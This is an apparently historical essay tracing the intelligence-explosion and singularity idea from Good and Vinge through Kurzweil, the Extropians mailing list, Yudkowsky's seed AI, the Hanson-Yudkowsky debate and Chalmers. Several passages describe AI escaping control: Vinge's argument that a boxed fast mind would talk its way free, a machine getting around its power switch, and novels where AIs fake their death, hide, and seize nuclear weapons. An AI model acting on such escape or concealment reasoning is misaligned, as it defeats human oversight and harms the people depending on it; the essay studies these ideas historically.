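Vinge's main claim was that people cannot predict a world run by minds greater than their own. A novelist has to work out what the characters would do, but could not think of the decisions that matter in such a world. Vinge wrote in 1983 that this already made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible. He argued that anyone setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. In 1993 he described "an opaque wall across the future".

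The same limit applies to forecasters. In a 1995 Wired interview, included in Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet, Vinge said he called the event a singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines repeatedly designing better machines. Vinge's singularity, the point beyond which people cannot predict the future, requires only one mind well beyond ours, even if that mind never improves itself. An intelligence explosion could also be partly predictable if something known, such as the supply of computer chips, limited its speed. In 1993, Vinge combined the two ideas, expecting greater intelligence to speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence "on a still-shorter time scale". He also considered more possible routes to superhuman intelligence than Good did, including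 computer networks, close links between people and machines, and biology.

The future after the singularity is less unpredictable than Vinge suggests. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Vinge himself made several predictions about that future, including possible human extinction and minds that copy themselves and merge.

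Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-like mind running very fast, and most speculation assumes something like this. "Strong superhumanity" is a different quality of thought, which speed alone may not produce. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would reach any human insight.

According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh used the fast-thinking dog in 2016 to argue the other side of the debate. He argued that no increase in speed would let a dog beat a decent human at chess, so faster computers need not become smarter than people. The example is unusual enough to suggest a link with Vinge, perhaps through another text. Vinge could accept Walsh's premise, because he did not expect superhuman intelligence to come from speed alone.

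### What Vinge took from Good

Vinge acknowledged his debt to Good. In his 1993 essay, which he presented at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor, he quoted Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine and the passage on the intelligence explosion, including the condition about docility that others often cut. He wrote that Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that an ultraintelligent machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

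That is a little unfair to Good, who had raised both redundancy and extermination. Good's only entries in Vinge's source list are the 1965 paper and the "Meta-Golden Rule", a principle that Vinge attributed to him but could not trace. In Vinge's paraphrase, the rule is that people should treat their inferiors as they would like their superiors to treat them. Vinge clearly remembered hearing of it in the 1960s, so some of Good's thinking may have reached him long before the *Omni* column. This does not show that he had heard of the intelligence explosion by then.

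Vinge's best-known addition to the case that superhuman machines are dangerous is his argument against confining them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had proposed in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that people could keep such machines behind physical barriers or under built-in rules and still use their results. Vinge called this proposal Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and thought neither method would work.

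Vinge argued against relying on physical barriers by asking readers to imagine being locked in their own house, with limited data access to captors who think a million times more slowly. Half a minute for the captors is about a year for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. The captors keep the prisoner for this advice, and any they act on gives the prisoner some influence over the outside world.

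Vinge thought built-in rules would fail for a different reason. He believed that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine plainly less able than an unrestricted one, and that competition would then favour the dangerous version even if the machine never outwitted anyone.

The prison analogy assumes that the machine would try to escape and that its captors could not stop it. The captors might ask only questions whose answers they can check, or use a second fast machine to examine the first one's recommendations. Either precaution would make escape harder but the machine less useful. Good's 1970 paper had already described a machine getting around its power switch, so the general point was older than Vinge's essay. Vinge added the difference in speed and a direct reply to someone who had proposed confinement.

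### *Colossus* and *The Adolescence of P-1*

Vinge thought competition would also defeat any attempt to ban superhuman machines. The military and economic advantages were so great, he wrote, that forbidding the machines "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Dennis Feltham Jones had described a similar rivalry in his 1966 novel *Colossus*. The United States gives a defence computer control of its nuclear weapons, then learns that the Soviet Union has built a similar computer. The two machines join forces and use the missiles to make both governments obey.

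lukeprog presents the novel as a race to build superintelligent computers. That reads a later concern into it, because the governments in the story are competing over defence and do not intend their machines to become superintelligent. The essay by Cade that the timeline quotes from the same year is closer to the modern argument. Cade reasoned that a government restricting what its machine could know would get worse decisions from it, while a government that removed the restrictions would hand over control. But any nation led by such a machine would come to dominate the others, so somebody would build one, and the process would end in a single world dictatorship.

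The idea of an arms race therefore appeared in a novel and an essay more than thirty years before Good took it up in 1998. Cade explained more clearly than Jones why leaders would give way, but of the two, only Jones suggested that rival machines might cooperate against the governments that built them.

In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a student at the University of Waterloo in Canada writes a program that breaks into mainframe computers over telephone links, copies itself and learns from its failures. When he sends a second program to kill it, the first hides and stops responding, and he assumes it has gone. Three years later, having spread to almost every computer in the United States, it contacts him in fluent English and pays him to develop a larger memory for it.

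According to lukeprog's timeline, P-1 finds ways to improve its own intelligence, fakes its death to grow in secret, and later turns on humans. Lukeprog also credits the novel with "convergent instrumental goals", which are goals such as survival and acquiring resources that are useful for almost any purpose. The label does not quite fit, because in the later theory a machine would seek these things even if nobody had programmed it to, whereas Ryan's student deliberately wrote a program that looks for more computers and avoids detection. P-1's turn against humans is also limited. It kills an investigator it considers dangerous but remains attached to the student who made it.

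The concealment is a more definite contribution. The people in Good's 1970 scenario know that they are dealing with a powerful machine, but nobody in Ryan's novel does. This matters for safety because people can't debate whether to switch off a machine they believe is no longer running.

Later technical authors have given the two novels little credit. Vinge's 1993 source list includes fiction by Poul Anderson, Greg Bear, Frank Herbert and Larry Niven, but nothing by Jones or Ryan, and neither is on his 2005 reading list. *TASRA* (2023), a classification of the risks that AI poses to society, says that fiction recognised the danger first, and gives Butler and the Czech playwright Karel Čapek as examples. The clearest acknowledgement from anyone working on AI risk is Muehlhauser's timeline, a forum post. Some authors may have absorbed the plots without citing them, but that would be hard to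 show, since a machine that hides and an arms race between machines are ideas simple enough for different people to invent independently.

*P-1* does have a place in the history of computer viruses. In Scientific American's *When and how did the metaphor of the computer 'virus' arise?*, the consultant Rob Rosenberger says that Ryan's novel and John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* (1975) helped to promote the idea of a program that copies itself. The evidence for Brunner's influence is firmer. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) recounts how John Shoch and Jon Hupp, at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, were looking for something to run on their experimental network when one of them remembered the novel. They named their programs "worms" after Brunner's "tapeworms". This evidence includes a known reader, an unusual word and an acknowledgement, and no one has produced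 any of these for *Colossus* or *P-1* in AI research.

### Kurzweil's forecast

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the singularity to a much larger public with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was among his readers. Kurzweil knew Vinge's work, and his website republishes the 1993 essay as *What is the Singularity?*

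Kurzweil plotted how much computation a fixed sum of money had bought over the previous century, found roughly exponential growth, and extended the curve until it reached an estimate of the human brain's computing power. Allowing time to work out the software by studying the brain, he expected human-level AI around 2029. He then extended the curve further and dated the singularity to 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to far exceed the combined intelligence of humanity.

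Vinge had also used trends in his 1993 forecast of superhuman intelligence within thirty years, relying largely on the hardware curves of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University whose web pages carried Vinge's essay. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. But he thought the trend could only suggest when the singularity would arrive, not what would follow, while Kurzweil extended the curve past that point. An exponential curve has no special point and never reaches infinity at a finite date, so Kurzweil's date of 2045 marks a level he chose as large enough to count as a singularity.

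Hardware trends are weak evidence about progress in software. In his 2005 talk, Vinge suggested that the best achievable software might improve only with the logarithm of hardware performance. Each doubling of hardware performance would then improve software by the same fixed amount, so exponential growth in computing power would produce only linear progress. In 1993 he had also written that if the singularity was not going to happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

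The *AGI Safety Literature Review* reports a different objection from the forecaster Theodore Modis. He argued that a logistic curve fits the data better than an exponential, and that the growth of complexity in the universe should have peaked around 1990. A logistic curve looks much like an exponential at first and then flattens out, so a good fit to past data cannot settle which curve growth will follow. Modis's objection is strongest against Kurzweil's grand curves of evolution and technology, and weaker against a forecast about computing power over the next couple of decades.

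Kurzweil differed from Vinge in tone as well as method. In the abstract of his 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that soon after superhuman intelligence arrives, "the human era will be ended", and in the essay he described human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the most frightening. Kurzweil expected people to merge with their machines and to overcome disease and ageing. Vinge had considered that route too, and had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be clearly safer than building AI. But humans would bring their evolved aggression with them, so by the end of the essay he was sure only that amplification might give people more options.

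By 2005 Vinge was more hopeful, but only about a "soft takeoff", which takes years. He saw many reasons for hope in that case and referred his audience to Kurzweil and Moravec. A "hard takeoff", he said, might take less than 100 hours and give no obvious warning. Under the heading "Hard takeoff as a Very Bad Thing", he said that it was very difficult to be optimistic about this kind and suggested that it might come at the climax of a military arms race. His only reference for a hard takeoff was "Blood Music", Greg Bear's 1983 story about intelligent cells.

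So Kurzweil's promise and Vinge's warning rest partly on different assumptions about speed. A smooth trend gives people decades to adapt, while Good's loop may not. By 2011 many readers knew the singularity mainly from Kurzweil and could easily miss this difference. That year The New Yorker wrote that Kurzweil invoked the singularity "in accents both ominous and worshipful", in a passage that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes.

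The warning also remains in Kurzweil's book. *SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test of robot behaviour based mostly on decisions from science fiction, includes *The Singularity Is Near* among its sources. It attributes to the book a decision in which an AI designing future generations of AI chooses raw processing power over safety.

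## From the Extropians mailing list to "seed AI"

Years before Kurzweil's bestsellers, a few hundred people were arguing about the singularity by email. They called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for the opposite of entropy. Most were American libertarians who hoped technology would let them live for ever and improve their minds. Their leader, the British-born philosopher Max More, had changed his name from Max O'Connor. In *The Tomorrow People*, a profile for The Observer, McClellan (1995) counted about 360 paid-up members and another 500 people who followed the mailing list. The Extropy Institute was an office upstairs in More's apartment, and McClellan thought the list was the group's real meeting place.

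Several members later shaped the debate about AI. Wikipedia's list of notable members, which *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* reproduces, includes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded the Singularity Institute, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as well as Drexler, Minsky and Kurzweil. It leaves out Moravec and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who moved in the same circles. Evans's *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1* probably gives the mailing list too much credit when it traces the AI risk movement, effective altruism and Bitcoin back to it. Drexler, Minsky and Kurzweil were well known before they joined, and some 2,000 people posted over about eight years, so a few were likely to become prominent whatever they read there.

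### What survives of the list

The public archive begins in late July 1996, about five years after the list did, and members disagreed about whether the list had ever been open before then. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, wrote that the old list had been private, so publishing it would require permission from "a ton of people". He guessed that it had been open at first, until somebody tried to sell the archives on an electronic marketplace. More (1996) replied the next day that he didn't think there had been an open period, and that one reason for the privacy was to let members speak without their employers finding out. Another member, Harvey Newstrom, recalled in 1999 that people had paid to join and could not copy postings to outsiders. More's account is more reliable than Freeman's guess because More had helped to set the policy, though it too rests on memory.

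It is less clear whether the early messages still exist. In another message that August, More (1996) wrote that there was no archive for the first five years. When Yudkowsky (1999) heard the same thing from Newstrom, he compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999) replied that he had practically everything since 1991 or 1992 and believed that a couple of other people did too. In 1996 he may have meant that there was no public archive. A few traces of those years survive elsewhere. In June 1994, Wilson (1994) forwarded the list's statistics, which show just 24 messages from 23 May to 3 June, to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list about cryptography and privacy.

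Wei Dai, the reader who corrected Muehlhauser's timeline, hosts an index of the public messages. A programmer has since used the AI model Claude to build a version that users can filter by keyword or topic. It covers about 256,000 messages over twenty years. About 130,000 come from the original list, and the rest come from its successor, whose archive starts about a year and a half after the old one stops. The dates need checking, because *Extropians*, an index to one batch of 1,633 messages, runs from July 1996 to February 2036.

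Because of the missing years, the archive can show that a phrase was in use by a certain date, but seldom when it was first used. It is more useful for following an argument between people who quote one another.

### One argument, 1996 to 1998

In September 1996, list member Dan Clemmensen argued that people and corporations are bad at improving themselves, but that a superintelligence running partly on computers would be good at it because it could understand and reprogram itself. On 22 September, Hanson (1996) quoted this and asked why such a system would understand itself any better than people do. He added that even if it did, the understanding might not lead to much improvement.

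Yudkowsky, then 17, took up the same dispute with Hanson eight weeks later. He had written that a smarter being is better able to invent still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". This is Good's argument, though neither man mentions Good. Hanson replied that the outcome depends on how quickly the task gets harder, since smarter beings might take longer to make the next improvement. On 16 November Yudkowsky (1996) answered with a calculation he called "recursive Moore's Law". It assumes that computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are computers, each doubling takes two years of their own time but half as much calendar time as the last, so computing power becomes infinite after four years.

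The sum is correct, because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. But it assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of thought. If each doubling needs twice as much thought as the last, researchers who think twice as fast only keep pace, and every doubling takes two calendar years. Computing power then grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If the difficulty more than doubles each time, progress slows. Yudkowsky was wrong to claim that his law would outpace any task, however its difficulty scaled, and Hanson's objection is still valid.

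Two years later, Hanson's website hosted a colloquium on Vinge's singularity. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* (1998) replies to several of the contributors, including Bostrom, so the two were in contact by then. In his contribution, More had no doubt about human-level AI but doubted that it would lead immediately to drastically superhuman AI. On 7 September, Yudkowsky called this the best objection anyone had raised (*Human AI to superhuman*, 1998). That evening he also announced a half-finished design called "Coding a Transhuman AI", whose second section was headed "Seed AIs". In the announcement, Yudkowsky (1998) credited More with prompting the design. While listing the principles that would decide whether More was right, Yudkowsky had realised that they needed a page of their own.

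Hanson joined in the next day. He wrote that humans have long been improving themselves, and that this experience shows that people make the easy improvements first, that growth comes mostly from many small gains, and that the whole world economy improves together. He asked why an isolated "seed AI" should find a long run of easy, large improvements when nothing else had. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that nothing else had improved itself in the relevant sense, because evolution optimises humans, whereas a seed AI would optimise itself. He expected sharp jumps separated by bottlenecks, because each gain in intelligence either makes the next one possible or does not.

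The dated messages are very strong evidence of More's part in the origin of seed AI, because they include the objection, the reply and an acknowledgement made at the time. Clemmensen's part is uncertain. He described a machine that reprograms itself on the same list two years before Yudkowsky's design, but that design was an answer to More, and the idea is simple enough that two programmers could have had it independently.

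Mike Perry had the idea of self-improving AI well before the list existed. Finney (1999), in *Mike Perry's work on self-improving AI*, told the list about Perry's doctoral project from 1984. Perry had hoped that a program able to work on itself would increase its intelligence exponentially and change the world, and he said he learned only later that Minsky had described the same vision in the 1960s. If Perry remembered correctly, he reached the main idea independently of Minsky, and the vision would probably have entered AI research without Yudkowsky.

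### A program that rewrites itself

Yudkowsky's seed AI is a program that rewrites its own code, whereas Good's main passage describes a machine that designs another machine, which somebody then has to build. Good and Minsky had both mentioned machines that improve themselves, but Yudkowsky made the idea the centre of a plan. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) describes a seed AI as "initially dumber than human" but able to redesign itself, and then to use its greater intelligence to redesign itself again.

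The change matters because it shortens each cycle of improvement. A new chip needs a factory, but a new version of a program can run as soon as it is finished. Yudkowsky (1998) explained the difference to the list by comparing AI with the enhancement of human intelligence. Enhancement has two stages, in which technology improves people and people improve the technology, and the surgical methods he had in mind would take years. AI has only one stage, so in principle a single program on a single set of computers could go from below human ability to far above it within days. It would need no help from the rest of the economy, whereas Good's version depends on suppliers, who would presumably notice what was happening.

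A program cannot give itself more hardware by rewriting its code, so Yudkowsky had to explain why it would not run out of computing power. In his answer to More, he suggested that the first working seed AI might be so badly written that it needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain to think at all. Once it learned to write code as efficient as the brain's, it would need only 1% of its hardware to match its old level of intelligence and could use the rest for further growth. If human programmers wrote more efficient code at the start, there would be less spare capacity, and the AI might get stuck at human level. Yudkowsky thought this delay would last ten years at most.

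The evidence from actual programs was poor. Yudkowsky called EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, the best existing example of a seed AI. EURISKO searched for useful rules of thumb, including rules for finding rules, and made discoveries in game-playing and chip design, but it never achieved runaway self-improvement. Yudkowsky (1999) thought that it and Perry's program had stalled because each had a limited set of rules, which could make only a limited set of improvements. After that, he thought, the rules might work faster but could not do anything of a new kind.

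Ordinary software behaves in a similar way. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives the example of a program that speeds up other programs and is then applied to its own code. The first pass might make it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more there is nothing left to gain. Defenders of seed AI have to explain what general intelligence would add to prevent this. Yudkowsky's answer in 1998 was that the AI would have to understand its own architecture well enough to design new abilities for itself, which no program had done. This gives little reason to think that anyone could build such an AI.

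### From haste to caution

At first, Yudkowsky wanted the singularity to happen as soon as possible. A few months after reading about Vinge's singularity in a library book, he published an essay, "Staring into the Singularity". In announcing it, he gave the "Interim Meaning of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" (Yudkowsky, 1996).

Yudkowsky also set out to spread the idea. That November, in *Nanotechnology* (1996), he wrote to a stranger who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*, complaining that the other Extropians only talked about making contact. He then proposed a form letter to introduce outsiders to the singularity. He predicted, in a passage that Finney (1996) quotes, that the idea would spread faster than Extropian culture because it was smaller and easier to remember. He wanted to leave out the word "Extropian" where possible, since "we are packaging the idea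 of the Singularity, not the cult phenomenon". This line is preserved in a reply from Twirlip of Greymist (1996), whose pseudonym adapts a character's name from Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Even these readers were unsure where Vinge had introduced the term. Finney named *Marooned in Realtime* and Yudkowsky a postscript to "Bookworm, Run!", but both appeared some years after the *Omni* column.

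Yudkowsky admitted early on that the singularity might kill everyone, but he remained committed to it. In September 1998, he wrote in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998) that he was still sure superintelligences would be ethical, but no longer sure that this would stop them from taking humans apart for their atoms. He asked whether it would be so horrible for humanity to die "giving birth to something greater". He said his commitment would be much the same whether the probability of such outcomes was 0% or 90%.

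*The Plan to Singularity* gives a more conventional reason for hurrying. Yudkowsky thought that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race, and that a superintelligence could prevent this if it came first. He set 2010 as the target date and preferred 2005. The plan called for an open-source AI project, an industry to pay for it and a non-profit institute to coordinate the work. It also called for "rich Singularitarians in Silicon Valley" and no interference from politicians, and advised readers to be ready to evade any regulation they could not stop.

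Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000 with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. Two months earlier, Yudkowsky (2000) had announced a new version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" with the words "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now thought a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had expected, so he dropped the plan for an industry in favour of a private research team.

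The change came with *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001), which the Institute published that June. It describes design features that would make an AI benevolent, and treats the differences between human and AI psychology as partly the result of designers' choices. If a machine's benevolence depends on its design, intelligence alone does not guarantee it, and whoever builds the first seed AI without working out how to make it benevolent may not get a second chance. On this view, building AI quickly, which had looked like the safe course in 1999, is itself dangerous.

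The Institute did not immediately abandon its goal of building a seed AI, but its stated purpose eventually changed. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that it "aims to reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky still believed that the explosion was possible and would be fast, but he no longer believed it would turn out well by default. No experiment or new program prompted this change. The Institute had been founded to speed up the singularity and now warned against it, though its account of how the explosion would happen stayed largely the same.

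### Who gets credit for "recursive self-improvement"

The terminology took some years to settle. Clemmensen wrote of "self-augmentation" in 1996, and Yudkowsky wrote of "self-enhancing" intelligences in 1998. In February 2002, Yudkowsky used "recursively self-enhancing" on SL4, a mailing list he had started. He also separated weakly self-improving processes, such as ordinary learning, from strongly self-improving ones, and distinguished an AI that changes what it knows from one that changes its source code.

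*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) lists the publication that introduced each of several dozen related terms, and credits "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky's chapter "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence". The chapter appeared in 2007 in a book that Goertzel co-edited, but a draft had been online since 2002, so the phrase is older than 2007. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) credits Good with the idea and says that Yudkowsky codified it in works of 2001 and 2007. The 2001 date is closer, though an earlier computer science paper may well have used the phrase.

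The research topic is older than the phrase. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, points out that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the founding event of AI research, proposed self-improvement as a subject. Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, reports that the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on it for more than three decades. Schmidhuber's "Gödel machine" is a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is an improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credits Yudkowsky with formalising RSI, which is odd because his definition was in words and Schmidhuber's was in mathematics. The article also places Yudkowsky's institute at the University of California, Berkeley, of which it was never a part. If the same mistake appears in other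 sources, it will be a good sign of copying.

Yudkowsky and his circle credited Good with a version of the idea that was partly their own. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues write that Good proposed machines "smart enough to make themselves smarter". On his website, Yudkowsky explains Good's term "intelligence explosion" as the idea that a sufficiently smart AI could rewrite itself. Good's famous passage is about designing better machines, and the self-upgrading machine is an aside. Readers who learned about Good from the Institute would think that seed AI dated from 1965.

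### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

Ten years after their exchange on the list, Hanson and Yudkowsky repeated it at much greater length on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. The Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the posts as a book in 2013, together with a later paper by Yudkowsky on the economics of self-improvement. The debate popularised the word "foom" for a sudden leap in an AI's abilities.

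Both men expected rapid growth. Hanson argued the same year that the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, might soon double every week to every month. They disagreed about whether one project could grow that fast alone and leave everyone else behind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky's book opens with "Fund UberTool?", a post by Hanson from 12 November 2008. Hanson noted that tools help to improve other tools, sometimes in loops. He imagined a company that claims to have found an especially good set of such tools and asks investors to fund it while it improves them in private, until it can take over much of the economy. He thought the investors should be sceptical, because a firm that trades with the rest of the world also gains from everybody else's improvements. His real-life example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory in the 1960s built computer tools to make its own work more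 productive. Its inventions, including the mouse, spread widely, but the laboratory never outgrew its rivals.

Yudkowsky thought the comparison failed because Engelbart's tools did not improve Engelbart's brain, whereas an AI would be improving the system that makes the improvements. Yampolskiy summarises several terms Yudkowsky proposed for what can happen next. In a "cascade" one development leads to another, in a "cycle" the later development also helps the earlier one, and an "insight" is new information that greatly increases the ability to find improvements. On this view, an AI with the right insights would not need to trade.

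That depends on what makes a mind intelligent. Hanson thought it was mostly content, meaning a vast store of particular facts and skills that is slow to gather and too large for a small team to gather alone. He admired Lenat's later project, Cyc, whose staff spent decades typing in common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky thought architecture mattered more, and pointed to the small biological differences between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains let people produce civilisation's knowledge without being given it first.

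Hanson and Yudkowsky drew on different kinds of history. Hanson used economic growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled roughly every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years or so under farming, and every 15 years or so under industry. Growth sped up enormously with each change, but many people shared in it, and no single village or factory took over the world. Yudkowsky's post *The First World Takeover* went back further, to the origin of life. According to one reader's summary in the comments, he was arguing that nobody could have predicted life by extrapolating from the previous nine billion years, and that only the chemistry of one small tidal pool turned out to matter.

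Neither history settles much of the disagreement. Hanson had only two transitions to generalise from, and the human brain, which Yudkowsky expected to change, stayed the same in both. The first replicating molecule had no competitors and took a very long time to fill the Earth, whereas an AI project would start with many rivals who could copy it.

### What modern AI adds

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the question in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go in a few days without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence for his side, because a simple general method had surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game. Hanson replied that Go was a poor guide to tasks that need many different abilities.

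Language models partly support both Hanson's and Yudkowsky's views. They get most of their knowledge from an enormous quantity of human writing, they need chips and data centres that only a worldwide economy can supply, and several companies have stayed close together at the front, all of which fits Hanson's view. But a fairly simple architecture absorbed that knowledge, whereas Lenat's staff typed in Cyc's by hand, and one system can now write software, translate and prove theorems, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected than to a market in separate specialised programs.

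Modern systems fit the idea of seed AI less well. A community wiki page, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, explains that it would be harder for neural networks and hand-coded projects such as Cyc to improve themselves than for an AI designed to do so. A neural network's abilities lie in billions of numbers that neither it nor its makers can read like a program. Schlak wrote in July 2026 that no AI could yet make a complete, improved copy of itself, although AI could already optimise small parts of its own software. The researcher Zitong Yang told him the main gap was verification, because the systems were not good enough at judging whether their own changes had worked.

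Researchers now describe a loop in which one model builds the next, which is closer to Good's version than to Yudkowsky's. Each new model needs its own training run, so each round takes much longer than editing a program. AI systems can also rewrite the software around a model, which is quicker, but Zhang and colleagues find that the gains from most such loops level off after a few rounds unless people supply an outside test of success.

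## How philosophers turned the argument into an academic subject

Good was an eminent statistician, but his 1965 paper made little impression on other academics. For the next 45 years, people mostly discussed the argument on mailing lists, in popular books and at workshops. David Chalmers, already one of the best-known philosophers of mind, regretted this in *The Singularity* (2010) and suggested that the idea's speculative flavour had put scholars off. His 59-page article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* attracted 26 responses, which he answered in *The Singularity: A Reply*. The Australian National University, where he worked at the time, lists 427 citations to the 2010 article.

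The Singularity Institute had a part in this. Chalmers says in his first footnote that an invitation to speak at its 2009 conference, the Singularity Summit, spurred him to think further about the subject. He also thanks Carl Shulman and Michael Vassar, who both worked at the Institute, for their comments. He had been interested in such questions since he was a student, before he first heard the word "singularity" in 1997, so the Institute probably gave him the occasion to write rather than the idea.

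Chalmers ends his quotation of Good's best-known passage with a full stop after "need ever make", which leaves out Good's condition that the machine be docile. Philosophers who first read Good in Chalmers's article would not have learned of this condition, although Chalmers spends much of the article on how to make the outcome good.

### Three premises and their defeaters

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

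1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument does not depend on the sudden leap that Yudkowsky expected. Each premise also includes the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. It might be a lack of interest, a deliberate ban, or a disaster such as nuclear war.

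The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained, in a post on the website of IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, that Chalmers would not define his terms and that "absent defeaters" meant absent anything that might get in the way. On that reading, the argument would show only that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. Chalmers is more careful in the printed article, where a discovery that machines cannot design better machines would count as a refutation of the third premise, not as a defeater. But he admits that the distinction is blurry for shortages of resources, and he defines his three levels by comparison without saying what intelligence is.

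Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles to an intelligence explosion were motivational, such as humans or the machines themselves deciding not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not prevent the research, because a foreign power might then succeed first. Vinge had made the same argument against a ban in 1993.

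Chalmers defends the first premise by arguing that the brain is a machine, which people should eventually be able to emulate, and that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers should be able to produce it faster. Some philosophers object that a program might lack real understanding. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a machine that did superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, and put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over half. That forecast now looks too cautious, because sixteen years later AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

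The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if improving it produces more intelligent systems. Human reproduction is not extendible, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not extendible past a certain point either, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm and extend the training. Companies have since made their models more capable in roughly this way, which is good evidence for the premise.

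The third premise is Good's argument, which depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each machine can design one that is 10% more intelligent than itself. After 49 generations, the newest is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% and so on, the total gain stays below 22%. Chalmers considered such diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle. He argued briefly against them that small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they design. His example was that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing important.

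Chalmers also shows that the argument does not need a general notion of intelligence. It needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a second ability that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming ability might grow explosively without increasing wisdom or happiness. This version fits the present situation better than the original because laboratories are trying to automate AI research in particular.

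### From a conclusion to a case for action

*Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter from the Singularity Institute, began as a joint project with Oxford. In a 2011 extended abstract, *The Intelligence Explosion*, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute and Nick Bostrom, director of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, said they would set out the assumptions behind an explosion, the evidence for them and why it matters. By the time the chapter came out, Muehlhauser had replaced Bostrom as co-author.

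While the two were still writing, Muehlhauser posted excerpts on Less Wrong and told readers that the new draft included much of their earlier feedback. He asked for more comments when the finished draft was under peer review for a volume then called *The Singularity Hypothesis*, from the academic publisher Springer. Forum readers were therefore contributing directly to the academic literature. The volume's contents page pairs chapters with replies by critics, and lists Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's old opponent, as the critic for this one.

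Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence explosion*, defend claims close to Chalmers's premises but state them as probabilities. They argue that human-level AI may well arrive before 2100, and that if it does, there is a good chance an intelligence explosion will follow. They add that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people care about, while a controlled one would bring enormous benefits, and they end the chapter by recommending ways to make a controlled one more likely. Chalmers had treated control as a question for philosophers to explore, but Muehlhauser and Salamon treated it as a reason to act now, which was also the case for supporting their own institute.

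Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) presented the argument at book length. Its publisher's description compares humanity's future with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves, and raises the question of whether people could achieve "a controlled detonation". Bostrom considers several routes to superintelligence, including self-improving AI, brain emulation, biological enhancement of humans and links between brains and computers. Vinge had listed similar routes in 1993. Having several routes strengthens the first part of the argument, because it does not depend on any single one working.

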